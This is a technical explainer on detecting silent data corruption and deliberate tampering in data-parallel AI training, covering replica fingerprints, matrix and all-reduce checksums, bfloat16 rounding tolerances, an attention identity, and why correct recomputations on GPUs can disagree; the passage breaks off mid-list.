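# Detecting corrupted updates in distributed AI training by recomputation and replica comparison

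## How a corrupted update enters a shared training run

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own portion of the training data. Many thousands of times in a run, the groups combine their results and use them to make the same small change to every copy. If one chip miscalculates or somebody deliberately alters a result, the error enters the combined result and affects every copy of the model.

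Engineers call the accidental form silent data corruption (SDC), in which hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. It is very rare on any one chip. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 18 incidents in 35 million graphics processor (GPU) hours of training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, or about one per two million GPU-hours. But a job on 10,000 GPUs uses two million GPU-hours in just over eight days. Google estimated a similar rate for different chips in *Gemini* (2023), with one event every week or two. The ByteDance count is a minimum because it includes only the incidents the detector caught. Large runs last weeks or months, so their developers should expect several incidents.

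### One training step

The standard arrangement is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model, called replicas, each process different data. All replicas should hold identical parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A replica may occupy one chip or, for a large model, hundreds.

At each step, every replica receives a different shard of the training examples. In the forward pass, it runs them through the model and computes the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The replicas compute different gradients because their shards contain different examples.

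The replicas then run an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums their gradients and gives every replica the result. Dividing the sum by the number of replicas gives the average gradient. *The Life of a Token* (2026) points out that the gradient is about as large as the model, so at two bytes per entry, the replicas of a model with 70 billion parameters have 140 gigabytes to synchronise. Most training code then clips the average. If the gradient norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) exceeds a set limit, the code scales the whole gradient down so that its norm equals the limit.

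Last, each replica runs the optimizer, which converts the gradient into a change to the parameters, called the update. Optimizers such as AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, known as the optimizer state. The job periodically saves the parameters and optimizer state to disk as a checkpoint so it can restart from there after a failure.

Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, boil all this down to three equations. With w for the parameters, s for the optimizer state and a subscript for whatever belongs to one replica only, and with the sum written as an average, they are:

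- gᵢ = f(dataᵢ, w)
- g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N
- (new w, new s) = u(w, s, g)

The replicas never exchange parameters after the third line. The documentation for PyTorch, a training framework, explains that they stay equal because they start from the same state and receive the same averaged gradients. Their equality therefore depends on each replica separately doing the same optimizer arithmetic correctly.

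### Where an error can get in

Nearly all the computation in training is the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes, which is also the least protected part. Data-centre chips guard their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair flipped bits. If the chip multiplies incorrectly, ECC doesn't detect the error and preserves the wrong product. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two coding models, lists arithmetic logic and pipeline registers as the unprotected parts. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds unprotected communication paths and memory errors of three or more bits.

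The evidence on memory as a source of corruption is mixed. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, rule it out for their incidents at ByteDance because ECC covers it. But Lei and colleagues, at the same company, traced one incident to memory. A 32-bit value saved during the forward pass came back in the backward pass with a single bit changed, and ECC raised no alarm. ECC can therefore miss memory errors, though one case doesn't show that memory is a common source of corruption.

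The remaining places where an error can enter are the transfer of gradients between machines, the summation inside the all-reduce, and the optimizer. Detection depends most on whether the error occurs before or after the replicas pool their gradients.

### Four replicas, two parameters

For example, suppose four replicas each hold a copy of a model with two parameters, currently (1.00, 2.00). The optimizer subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient from the parameters. The four correct gradients are (0.5, −0.2), (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, −0.4) and (0.7, −0.3), which average to (0.4, −0.2).

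In case A, replica 3 computes the first entry of its gradient as 1.6 instead of 0.1. In case B, all the gradients are correct, but in the optimizer step replica 3 subtracts 0.02 from the first parameter instead of 0.04.

| | Correct step | Case A: wrong gradient | Case B: wrong optimizer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from replica 3 | (0.1, −0.4) | (1.6, −0.4) | (0.1, −0.4) |
| Average after all-reduce | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.775, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.2) |
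| New parameters, replicas 1, 2 and 4 | (0.96, 2.02) | (0.9225, 2.02) | (0.96, 2.02) |
| New parameters, replica 3 | (0.96, 2.02) | (0.9225, 2.02) | (0.98, 2.02) |

A single flipped bit is enough to cause case A. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit number format, changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). For example, bit 2 is 0 in the number 0.1, so flipping it multiplies the number by 16, to about 1.6.

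After the wrong gradient in case A, all four replicas hold the same wrong parameters. If the engineers compute a fingerprint of each replica, a short value derived from the exact bits of its parameters, the four fingerprints will match, because matching fingerprints show only that the replicas are identical, not that their parameters are correct.

Averaging dilutes the error. The excess of 1.5 shrinks to 0.375 across four replicas and would shrink to 0.0015 across a thousand. But a flip of the top exponent bit multiplies a small number by 2¹²⁸, an error too large to average out over any realistic number of replicas. If the faulty result is NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined value), the sum is also NaN, however many correct terms it contains. Meta (2025) describes such values spreading until the whole cluster halts.

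Clipping helps only partly. If replica 3 had sent 400 as its first entry, the average would be about (100.4, −0.2). Clipping that to a norm of 1 gives roughly (1.0, −0.002), so the new parameters are (0.90, 2.0002). The clipped step is a tolerable size, but the faulty number determines almost all of its direction, and the second parameter hardly moves. The damage lasts longer if the optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. With AdamW's common β₂ setting of 0.999, an outlier in the running average of squared gradients still has half its weight after about 690 steps. AdamW divides by the square root of that average, so the affected parameter moves too little during that time.

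Real errors are often much smaller than the one in the table. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. At the worst step on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's norm. During pretraining, the parameters still drifted from those of a healthy machine, while the loss curves remained nearly identical.

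Case B is easier to catch because replica 3's fingerprint differs from the one the other three replicas share. But the error spreads at the next step. Replica 3 computes its gradient from (0.98, 2.02), a slightly different model, and the all-reduce mixes that gradient into the average that every replica applies, so the healthy replicas become slightly wrong too. With this simple optimizer, every replica adds the same updates, so the gap of 0.02 persists and a later comparison will still find it. By then, however, copying the parameters from replica 1 no longer restores the correct run.

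A mismatch can come from software as well as from a bad chip. Poolside found one replica drifting because its checkpoint software had left that replica's optimizer constants in 64-bit precision, while all the other replicas used 32-bit.

Majority voting can also fail, because an error during the all-reduce can give most or all replicas the same wrong value. *Checkmate* (2025) describes the all-reduce as usually having two stages, a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. In the common ring version, the machines cut the gradient into chunks and pass partial sums around a ring, each adding its own share, until every machine holds one finished chunk. The finished chunks then travel around the ring again, and each machine copies what it receives. An error in the addition gives every machine the same wrong sum, as in case A, while an error in the copying reaches only the machines further along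 the ring. Suppose replica 1 holds the finished sum for the first parameter and a bit flips on the way to replica 2. Replica 2 passes the bad copy on to replicas 3 and 4, so a majority vote would reject replica 1's value, the only correct one.

Elsen and colleagues saw this pattern in practice when a third of their machines shared one fingerprint and two thirds shared another. They could not tell which group was right. By contrast, Lei and colleagues saw no incident they could attribute to communication, and they suggest that the layers of checks on network links are the reason. Corruption in transfer is probably the rarer route, but one apparent case makes it hard to dismiss.

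### Redundancy that comes free and redundancy that costs extra

Data parallelism already keeps a copy of the parameters and optimizer state in each replica, and comparing these copies takes a few bytes of communication per replica. Elsen and colleagues note that the comparison is impossible under full sharding, which saves memory by splitting the state across all machines so that each piece exists only once. Poolside splits the state within each replica but keeps several whole replicas, so it can still compare them.

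In data parallelism, each replica processes different examples, so no other replica computes a gradient that should match replica 3's in case A. Checking that gradient requires repeating the calculation. Some training code already repeats the forward pass during the backward pass to avoid storing intermediate results, so a second forward calculation is available without extra work. The backward pass still runs only once.

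Ma and colleagues propose adding a "shadow" replica that picks one ordinary replica at each step, processes the same data and compares gradients. With four ordinary replicas, this adds 25% more hardware and checks each replica once every four steps on average. With a hundred, it adds only 1% because it checks a smaller share of the gradients, reaching each replica once every hundred steps on average.

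### Detection, confirmation, localisation, recovery

Catching a corrupted update involves four separate tasks, and a method may do one of them well and be no use for the others.

Detection means noticing that a step may have gone wrong, for instance because the gradient norm jumped. Difficult training data can also cause a jump, so a suspected error still needs confirmation that the result was incorrect. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google reran about 0.25% of training steps because they looked suspicious, and only 6% of those reruns revealed real hardware corruption. Confirmation normally requires a second computation, and a small mismatch indicates corruption only if healthy chips would have matched bit for bit, which rounding often prevents.

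Localisation means finding the machine at fault. In case A, the parameters don't show that the fault was in replica 3, so engineers have to recompute the individual gradients. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that investigating numerical failures in a run on about 32,000 GPUs took from several hours to multiple days.

Recovery means returning training to a state the error has not affected, usually by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. It can begin before the exact source of the error is known. Zheng and colleagues remove the whole suspicious group of machines, restart the job without it, and then work out which GPU was defective.

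### What a second computation can settle

How much a rerun proves depends on why the first result was wrong.

A transient fault, such as a particle of radiation striking a circuit, affects one calculation and leaves the hardware undamaged, so only the model needs repair afterwards. Xia and colleagues detect these faults by comparing two executions of the same calculation. The fault should not affect both in the same way, so any mismatch reveals it, even when both run on the same chip.

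Most of the corruption that recent production studies describe stems from the characteristics of a particular device and can repeat. Facebook's engineers had already reported such errors in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), and every incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPU. Defective chips err at very different rates. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had triggered each alarm, they got wrong results anywhere from every time to once in a hundred million replays.

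A chip that fails every time may repeat the same wrong answer, and rerunning the computation on that chip would then miss the error, so the second computation should run on different hardware. A chip that fails rarely will probably pass its retest. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run diverged. If the true rate is one in 50, it takes 35 runs to have an even chance of seeing the fault again and about 150 to have a 95% chance. A clean rerun that differs from the original still confirms that the original was wrong, but it doesn't show that the chip is sound.

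Tampering, the deliberate alteration of a gradient or update in a machine or in transit, invalidates the assumptions behind these comparisons. The replay system of Zheng and colleagues relies on at least one replica being healthy and on defective machines not all producing the same wrong fingerprint. These assumptions are reasonable for rare, independent faults. But an attacker who controls one machine can have it return the same altered gradient on request or compute correctly during replays, and one who controls several can make their fingerprints match.

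Recomputation can reliably detect deliberate tampering only if it runs on hardware the tamperer does not control, on steps they could not predict. The checker also needs the original data shard and starting parameters from a source the tamperer could not alter, because a correct calculation on doctored data will reproduce the doctored gradient exactly. The checker must compare its result with the gradient the other replicas received, because the sending machine's own copy will pass if the gradient was altered in transit.

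## Checksums on matrix products and summed gradients

Recomputing a gradient takes as much computation as computing it the first time. Some operations can be checked with far less computation than repeating them, because a correct result must satisfy an equation that is quick to test. These include matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, and the addition inside an all-reduce.

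### The check on a matrix product

Suppose a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B. Write 1 for a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by 1 adds up each of its rows. Grouping makes no difference to a matrix product, so

(AB)1 = A(B1)

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side reaches the same totals without using the product, by adding up the rows of B and then multiplying A by the resulting column. For example:

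- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which sum to 41 and 93.
- B1 is (11, 15), and A(B1) is (1×11 + 2×15, 3×11 + 4×15), which is also (41, 93).

If the chip returns 58 instead of 50, the second row sums to 101 and the check fails by 8. The same check on columns predicts totals of 62 and 72, but the faulty product gives 62 and 80. The second row and second column are both off by 8, so the wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 8 repairs it.

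Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 69 billion multiply-and-add steps. The row check takes about 50 million operations, less than a thousandth as many.

*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) credits the idea to Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham, who introduced it in 1984 as algorithm-based fault tolerance. According to *Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions in Practice* (2024), each new application since then, including convolutional networks and the LU and Cholesky matrix factorisations, has needed its own paper.

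*CodeNet* (Dutta, Bai and colleagues, 2019) extended such checks to every stage of neural-network training. The main obstacle was the nonlinear function between layers, which breaks the checksum equation, so CodeNet protects the multiplications in each layer separately. If the optimizer subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, the checksum of the new parameters must equal the old checksum minus the same multiple of the gradient's checksum, so the parameters don't have to be encoded again after every step.

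Checking that equation would catch the wrong optimizer step in case B of the previous section. The old parameters summed to 3.00 and the average gradient's entries to 0.2, so subtracting 0.1 times that gradient should give new parameters that sum to 2.98. Replica 3's new parameters, (0.98, 2.02), sum to 3.00. But AdamW divides by a square root, so its updates don't satisfy the equation.

The matrix check also cannot detect inputs that were corrupted before they reached the chip, whatever arithmetic it uses. Both sides of the equation use the same A and B, so if A is already wrong, the two sides still agree even though the product is wrong.

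### The same check on an all-reduce

In an all-reduce, replica i contributes a gradient gᵢ. Let its checksum cᵢ be the sum of the gradient's entries, and let G be the summed gradient that every replica receives. Adding up the entries of G means adding up every entry of every gradient, and the order doesn't matter, so

sum of the entries of G = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

In exact arithmetic, the checksum of the summed gradient equals the sum of the replicas' checksums, and in floating-point arithmetic the two differ by rounding. The replicas can therefore all-reduce their checksums alongside their gradients, which adds one number per replica, and each replica can check its own copy of the summed gradient against the summed checksum.

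If two replicas have gradients (1, 2) and (3, −1), their checksums are 3 and 2, which total 5. The summed gradient is (4, 1), whose entries also total 5. If an error changes it to (6, 1), the entries total 7 and the check fails.

This test can show which replicas are correct when comparing fingerprints cannot. In the ring example from the previous section, a majority vote would have rejected replica 1's correct value. If the checksums arrived intact, replica 1 passes the checksum test and the other three replicas fail it.

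A plain sum misses errors that cancel. If one entry rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, the summed gradient becomes (6, −1), which still totals 5. The remedy is to multiply each entry by a random weight before adding. With the weights 3 and 7, the arithmetic becomes:

| | Gradient | Plain checksum | Weighted checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 3×1 + 7×2 = 17 |
| Replica 2 | (3, −1) | 2 | 3×3 − 7×1 = 2 |
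| Expected total | | 5 | 19 |
| Correct sum | (4, 1) | 5 | 3×4 + 7×1 = 19 |
| Corrupted sum | (6, −1) | 5 | 3×6 − 7×1 = 11 |

An error now escapes detection only if its weighted sum is zero. Once every weight except that of one corrupted entry is fixed, at most one value of the remaining weight can make the sum zero. So if each weight is drawn at random from a million possible values, an error that doesn't depend on the weights has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping. The chance is slightly higher with floating-point numbers, because the sum only has to fall within the tolerance. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) makes a similar trade-off for sums spread over many machines in data-processing systems, accepting a small chance of missing an error in order to send very little data.

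The weights must be secret to protect against a deliberate forger. Someone who knows they are 3 and 7 can add 7 to the first entry and subtract 3 from the second without changing the weighted total. The replicas also need new weights at each step, because anyone who can read both the gradients and their checksums gains one equation for the weights each time.

Keeping the weights secret isn't enough if the forger can also alter the checksums. A forger who doubles both the summed gradient and the checksum total keeps the two in agreement without knowing the weights. The checksums therefore need their own protection.

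A checksum on the summed gradient cannot detect an error made before the replica took its checksum. In case A of the previous section, replica 3 computed (1.6, −0.4) instead of (0.1, −0.4). Its checksum is 1.2, the other three are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and the total is 2.3. The summed gradient is (3.1, −0.8), which also totals 2.3, because the all-reduce correctly added the gradients it received, including the wrong one. A compromised replica can evade the check in the same way by altering its gradient first and then computing a correct checksum of the result.

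### Four kinds of code

Engineers use several short codes to guard data, and it is easy to expect too much of the wrong one.

| Code | What it detects | Still valid after gradients are added? | Resists a deliberate forger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link error code | Bits that change on one network hop | No | No, because anyone can recompute it |
| Linear checksum | Errors in transfer or addition that exceed the rounding | Yes | Only with secret weights and protected checksums |
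| XOR fingerprint | Almost any difference between two results that should match exactly | No | No |
| Keyed cryptographic code | Any change by someone without the key | Only in special "homomorphic" forms | Yes, unless the forger holds the key |

Link error codes protect a message as it travels from one machine to the next. In a ring all-reduce, every hop carries a new partial sum, so every machine must compute a new code. If a machine makes an addition error, it attaches a valid code to the wrong sum, and the next machine accepts it.

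An XOR fingerprint records, for each bit position, whether the count of ones across all the binary numbers in a tensor is odd or even. For example, the fingerprint of 0110 and 0011 is 0101. Changing any single bit changes the fingerprint, however little it affects the number's value. But two flips in the same bit position cancel, and swapping two numbers leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Xia and colleagues reduce these risks by keeping two 64-bit fingerprints of each tensor, one of which also depends on each number's position in the tensor.

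Comparing fingerprints doesn't allow for small numerical differences, so it works only where healthy hardware would reproduce exactly the same bits. It can't check a sum, because the fingerprints of two gradients don't determine the fingerprint of their total.

Lei and colleagues use fingerprints to compare a stretch of the forward pass with its repetition during the backward pass. They fingerprint only the last operation in the stretch, which saves work, reasoning that any earlier error will change the final output. It usually does, but a later operation can round a small error away or reduce it to zero. The check then misses the error, even though the backward pass still uses the wrong intermediate value.

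A message authentication code is a tag that only someone with a secret key can produce. An ordinary tag verifies one exact message, so it cannot verify the sum of that message and another. *TimeCrypt* (2018), a system for encrypted data streams, uses homomorphic tags, which let a client verify a total without seeing the messages that were added.

A simple version of such a tag adds a fresh secret number kᵢ to replica i's weighted checksum. The tags then add up to the weighted checksum of G plus the sum of the secret numbers, which a checker with the key can subtract. Doubling both G and its tag would no longer pass the check, because it would double the secret numbers too. Cryptographic tags need exact arithmetic, so in training the replicas would have to convert their gradients to integers before adding them. If every replica holds the key, the tags protect against an intruder on the network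 but not against a compromised replica.

Who adds up the gradients matters more as networks take over the work. Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023), in *HEAR*, point out that existing systems send unprotected data to the network switches that sum it in an all-reduce. They propose encrypting the data in a form that the switches can still add. This keeps the gradients private, but it doesn't by itself prove that a switch added them correctly.

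### Checks in working systems

A checksum on the all-reduce is cheap and easy to derive, yet published systems tend to guard communication in other ways.

Grid, a physics code for supercomputers, checks individual messages. *Correctness Verification Infrastructure for HPC Codes*, a guide that draws on Grid, describes how. The sending GPU computes a checksum of each packet and attaches it, and the receiving side recomputes it after copying the data onto its own GPU. This checksum covers more of the data's path than a link code does, including the copies in and out of GPU memory. The guide reports that silent corruption occurs in the buffers used for these copies, and that some GPU software signals completion before the work has finished.

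Grid also "salts" each checksum by mixing in the packet's index plus 1,000 times the message's tag number. Without the salt, two intact packets could be swapped and both would still pass. The salt doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone can work it out from the packet's position. For global sums, the guide recommends running the step twice in a fixed order and comparing the results bit for bit.

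*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents PAFT, a method that repairs the effects of errors in summed gradients instead of checking the sums. Corrupted communication can give replicas different gradients, which makes their parameters drift apart. PAFT periodically synchronises the parameters, and does so more often when the replicas have diverged further. In experiments on ResNet, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, training recovered from many such errors.

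PAFT responds to disagreement between replicas, so it does not respond when every replica receives the same wrong sum. As in case B, synchronising the replicas makes them agree but does not necessarily restore the correct parameters. A linear checksum would catch the wrong sum before the optimizer used it.

The method most similar to that checksum is in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), which addresses training among strangers. Participants broadcast norms and inner products of their gradients (an inner product is a weighted checksum), and the others use them to verify the combined result. A participant who finds an inconsistency can accuse the sender. If the result is suspiciously far from too many of the honest gradients, all the participants repeat the aggregation.

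For accidental faults, the importance of this depends on how often communication corrupts data. As the previous section noted, Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from communication, which they credit to the layers of checks on network links. Arithmetic units have few built-in end-to-end checks.

This is plausible, but their detectors monitored the computation. Only a failed job or one of their occasional whole-job replays would have revealed a corrupted all-reduce, so they could have missed a rare one. Software bugs can also corrupt an all-reduce, and link codes don't catch them. Poolside's hash checks exposed bugs in its collective communication code as well as defective chips. Such bugs seem a better reason to check the all-reduce than faulty cables.

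### Why bfloat16 rounding hides faults

The examples so far have used exact arithmetic. In practice, checksums need a tolerance for rounding error, and that tolerance has to be large with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

A bfloat16 number stores its digits in seven mantissa bits, so the values it can represent between 16 and 32 are an eighth apart. Suppose each row of a product has 4,096 entries, most of them around 20. Storing each entry in bfloat16 introduces a rounding error of up to a sixteenth. These errors partly cancel, but their sum across the row is still typically about 2, so a checksum on the row can't reliably distinguish a fault that changes one entry by 1 from rounding error.

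The textbook tolerance doesn't work for bfloat16. It equals Ku, where K is the number of terms in each sum and u is the relative spacing of the number format, and its derivation holds only if Ku is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives Ku as about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers (float32) and about 32 for bfloat16. A relative tolerance of 32 would accept a result that was wrong by 3,200 per cent. Ma and colleagues found that the check raised false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16, so they ran their tests in float32. The check still missed the corruption on 14 of 15 defective machines.

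Khosla set the tolerance by measurement instead. For each row, the test divides the difference between the two sides of the equation by the row total computed from the absolute values of the entries in A and B. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one GPU, collected about 80 million of these ratios, and fitted a curve to the largest. Extrapolating the curve gave a threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶, which only one fault-free multiplication in a million should exceed. For the random matrices in the experiment, whose products typically have entries around 20, this threshold corresponds to an error of about 13 in a single entry.

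Khosla then flipped bits in the stored product:

| Single bit flipped | Caught |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Sign | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

The check also missed all 400 cases in which two or four of the lowest bits were flipped. Before collecting any data, Khosla had set a target of catching 90% of exponent flips, which the detector did not meet. The false-alarm rate of one in a million also looks optimistic, because the largest ratio in an earlier run of only 2,000 clean multiplications was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold.

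The check caught between 73% and 81% of sign flips at every sum length K from 512 to 8,192, with no trend. Khosla had expected it to miss more faults in longer sums, but the rounding noise and the effect of the fault shrank at the same rate relative to the row's total.

Summing too many values before comparing hides faults. An earlier version of the detector reduced the whole product to a single number before comparing, and it caught none of 1,800 sign and mantissa flips. Summing 4,096 independent rows increases the noise about 64-fold, while the fault stays the same size. When the check compared row by row in the same setting, it caught 155 of 200 sign flips.

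The same applies to the all-reduce. A single checksum for a gradient with 70 billion entries would accumulate rounding noise from every entry. A separate checksum for every few thousand entries is far more sensitive, still adds little traffic, and shows roughly where the error is.

A severe fault can make the gap infinite or undefined (NaN). A "greater than" comparison with NaN is always false, so a simple threshold test may miss the worst errors. Khosla's analysis code for the retracted results in *Calibrating the Checksum* had this bug, which hid up to 14% of faults in some settings. A detector has to raise an alarm on any non-finite value.

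### Accumulating the checksum in float32

Lei and colleagues' detector avoids most of the rounding noise by computing the checksum before the matrix product is rounded to bfloat16. When a modern GPU multiplies bfloat16 matrices, it adds up the terms of each entry in a float32 accumulator and rounds to bfloat16 only when it stores the result. The detector uses the values in the accumulators. Float32 has 16 more mantissa bits than bfloat16, so the spacing between adjacent values is 65,536 times finer.

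To measure the benefit, they ran 500 training iterations without faults and recorded the median checksum difference for each operation, using float32. They used these medians as the reference for the size of the injected errors. They then added an error to a random entry during the computation, repeating each setting 100 times.

| Size of error, relative to the median float32 difference | Caught with bfloat16 checksums | Caught with float32 checksums |
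|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

At the median scale, float32 checksums caught nearly all errors, while bfloat16 checksums did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. This is consistent with production experience, where checksums of bfloat16 outputs never located a fault.

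The 80% in the first row is surprising, because an error a tenth the size of the usual rounding difference should be hard to detect. No false-alarm rate is reported for the experiment, and the detector may be using a tight threshold. A tight threshold is practical because the detector replays any suspicious multiplication and reports a fault only if the replay differs bit for bit, so a false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't stop the run. The detector also adjusts the threshold during training, for example doubling it after an alarm and halving it after a period without alarms.

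The float32 check takes its checksum before the chip rounds and stores the product, so it would miss errors introduced in those steps, including the bit flips that Khosla injected. Khosla's check reads the stored product and can catch those flips if they are large enough.

### An identity for attention

Attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others, consists of several matrix products with a nonlinear step between them. Checking each product separately would take a lot of computation, but Lei and colleagues found a single equation that can check much of the calculation.

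Attention computes a matrix of weights, P, from two inputs, Q and K (here K is a matrix, not the length of a sum). It then multiplies P by a third input, V, to produce the output O = PV. Each row of P holds the weights that determine how much each token contributes to one token's output. Softmax produces these rows and makes each sum to 1, so P1 = 1, where 1 is the vector of all ones.

Write dO for the gradient of the loss with respect to O, and dV for the gradient with respect to V. The backward pass computes dV = PᵀdO, where the superscript T swaps rows and columns. Multiplying by a row of ones on the left adds up each column:

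1ᵀdV = 1ᵀPᵀdO = (P1)ᵀdO = 1ᵀdO

The column sums of dV must therefore equal the column sums of dO. For example, let P have rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and let dO have rows (4, 0) and (2, 8). Then dV has rows (4, 4) and (2, 4). The columns of both gradients sum to 6 and 8.

Checking this equation takes little computation and can expose errors from both the forward and backward passes, not only in the last multiplication. To save memory, the widely used FlashAttention software doesn't store P. In the backward pass, it recomputes the product of Q and K, then rebuilds P using a normalising constant for each row that it saved during the forward pass. If the product or a constant is wrong, the affected row of P will usually no longer sum to 1, and the column sums will disagree.

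This check can't expose an error in Q or K that occurred before attention began. Softmax turns wrong inputs into wrong weights that still sum to 1, so the identity still holds exactly. This gap matters because when Xia and colleagues injected faults throughout the forward pass, those in Q and K did the most lasting damage to training but barely changed the loss at the time. They therefore compute Q and K twice and compare the fingerprints.

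## Why two correct recomputations can disagree

Comparing fingerprints works only if healthy hardware reproduces exactly the same bits, and often it doesn't. Two healthy GPUs can both compute a gradient correctly and still differ in the last few digits, and a single GPU can get a different result when it repeats the same computation.

### The order of addition

The main cause is rounding. A float32 number has 24 significant bits, so near 100 million the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again, which means that

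- (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum, even if the chip rounds correctly at every step.

Each entry of a matrix product may be a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits such a sum among many parallel units and then combines the partial results. Changing the split, or the order in which the partial results are combined, can change the last bits of the answer. The difference carries into later training steps because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration that differ only in such small effects produce meaningfully different models.

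Some of this variation appears even between identical reruns. The rest appears only between different configurations, each of which repeats its own result exactly. Copying the original configuration removes the differences between configurations, but engineers can remove the differences between identical reruns only by changing how the computation runs.

### Differences between identical reruns

Atomic additions let many GPU threads add to the same memory location without overwriting each other. The hardware adds the values in the order they arrive, which depends on memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on scatter-add, an operation that adds values into chosen positions of a tensor. Repeated runs on the same inputs gave outputs spread over roughly 0.003 on either side of their mean. Fixing the order of addition made the outputs identical bit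 for bit.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) looked for such randomness in inference, where a trained model produces text. The only source was atomic additions in a few kernels (GPU programs) that unpack weights stored as compressed integers. Everything else repeated bit for bit when the setup stayed the same. Training is harder to repeat exactly because atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, as Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertiSum*.

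Kernel autotuning can also change a rerun's result. GPU libraries contain several kernels for the same operation, and an autotuner times them and picks the fastest. If two kernels are almost equally fast, timing noise can decide between them, so a job may use a different kernel after a restart. Even if each kernel repeats its own results exactly, the two can give different results because they add terms in different orders.

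The all-reduce is another source of disagreement. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, selects a ring or a tree for summing gradients, and the number of parallel channels, based partly on the network. If a network card fails or the bandwidth fluctuates, NCCL may therefore sum the gradients in a different order even though the job's settings are the same. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on five network topologies for 100 steps and found that the losses differed by thousandths.

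Comparing replicas within one run avoids this last problem. In a ring all-reduce, every replica receives a copy of the same finished sum, so the bits should match regardless of the order of addition. Someone who recomputes the sum later has to add in the same order to be sure of getting the same bits.

### Differences between configurations

The parallel layout, or how a job divides the model and data among GPUs, determines where long sums split. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs share a single matrix product, so changing the number of GPUs moves the split points. Rhyner and colleagues divided the same eight-billion-parameter model among four GPUs instead of two. Repeated runs on two GPUs matched bit for bit, but the four-GPU layout changed some of the model's predicted tokens. In MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in bfloat16.

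Zheng and colleagues compared training on 64 healthy GPUs with training on 64 GPUs that included faulty hardware, and with training on 128 healthy GPUs. The healthy 128-GPU run diverged further from the healthy 64-GPU run than the corrupted run did. So an engineer who replays a suspicious job on fewer machines to save money can't tell from the loss whether a difference comes from a fault or from the smaller scale.

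Rounding order may not explain all of that gap. The plotted losses differ by amounts more than a hundred times larger than in the topology experiment. The training software also picks different parallel strategies at different scales, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Differences in software version or batch size can also make correct recomputations disagree. Changing the batch size changes the shape of the matrices, which can lead the library to pick a different kernel. Cankaya found that adding other requests to a batch usually changed the numerical results for the first request, but the text of the added requests never affected them. Major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. A recomputation done months later therefore needs the old software as well as the old checkpoint.

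GPUs of the same model usually produce identical results. In Cankaya's tests, A100 cards from two cloud providers gave the same bits despite having different physical connectors. A check that recomputes a suspicious step on other hardware can therefore use a spare card of the same model as the reference.

Different GPU models often return different results for the same calculation. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) computed the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001). The large terms cancel, so the exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returned 0.

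Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several causes besides the order of addition:

- **Fused arithmetic.** A chip can calculate a × b + c with one rounding at the end or with a rounding after each operation. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61 comes to −0.0012 if the chip rounds once. If it first rounds the product, 5.6088, to 5.61, the answer is 0.
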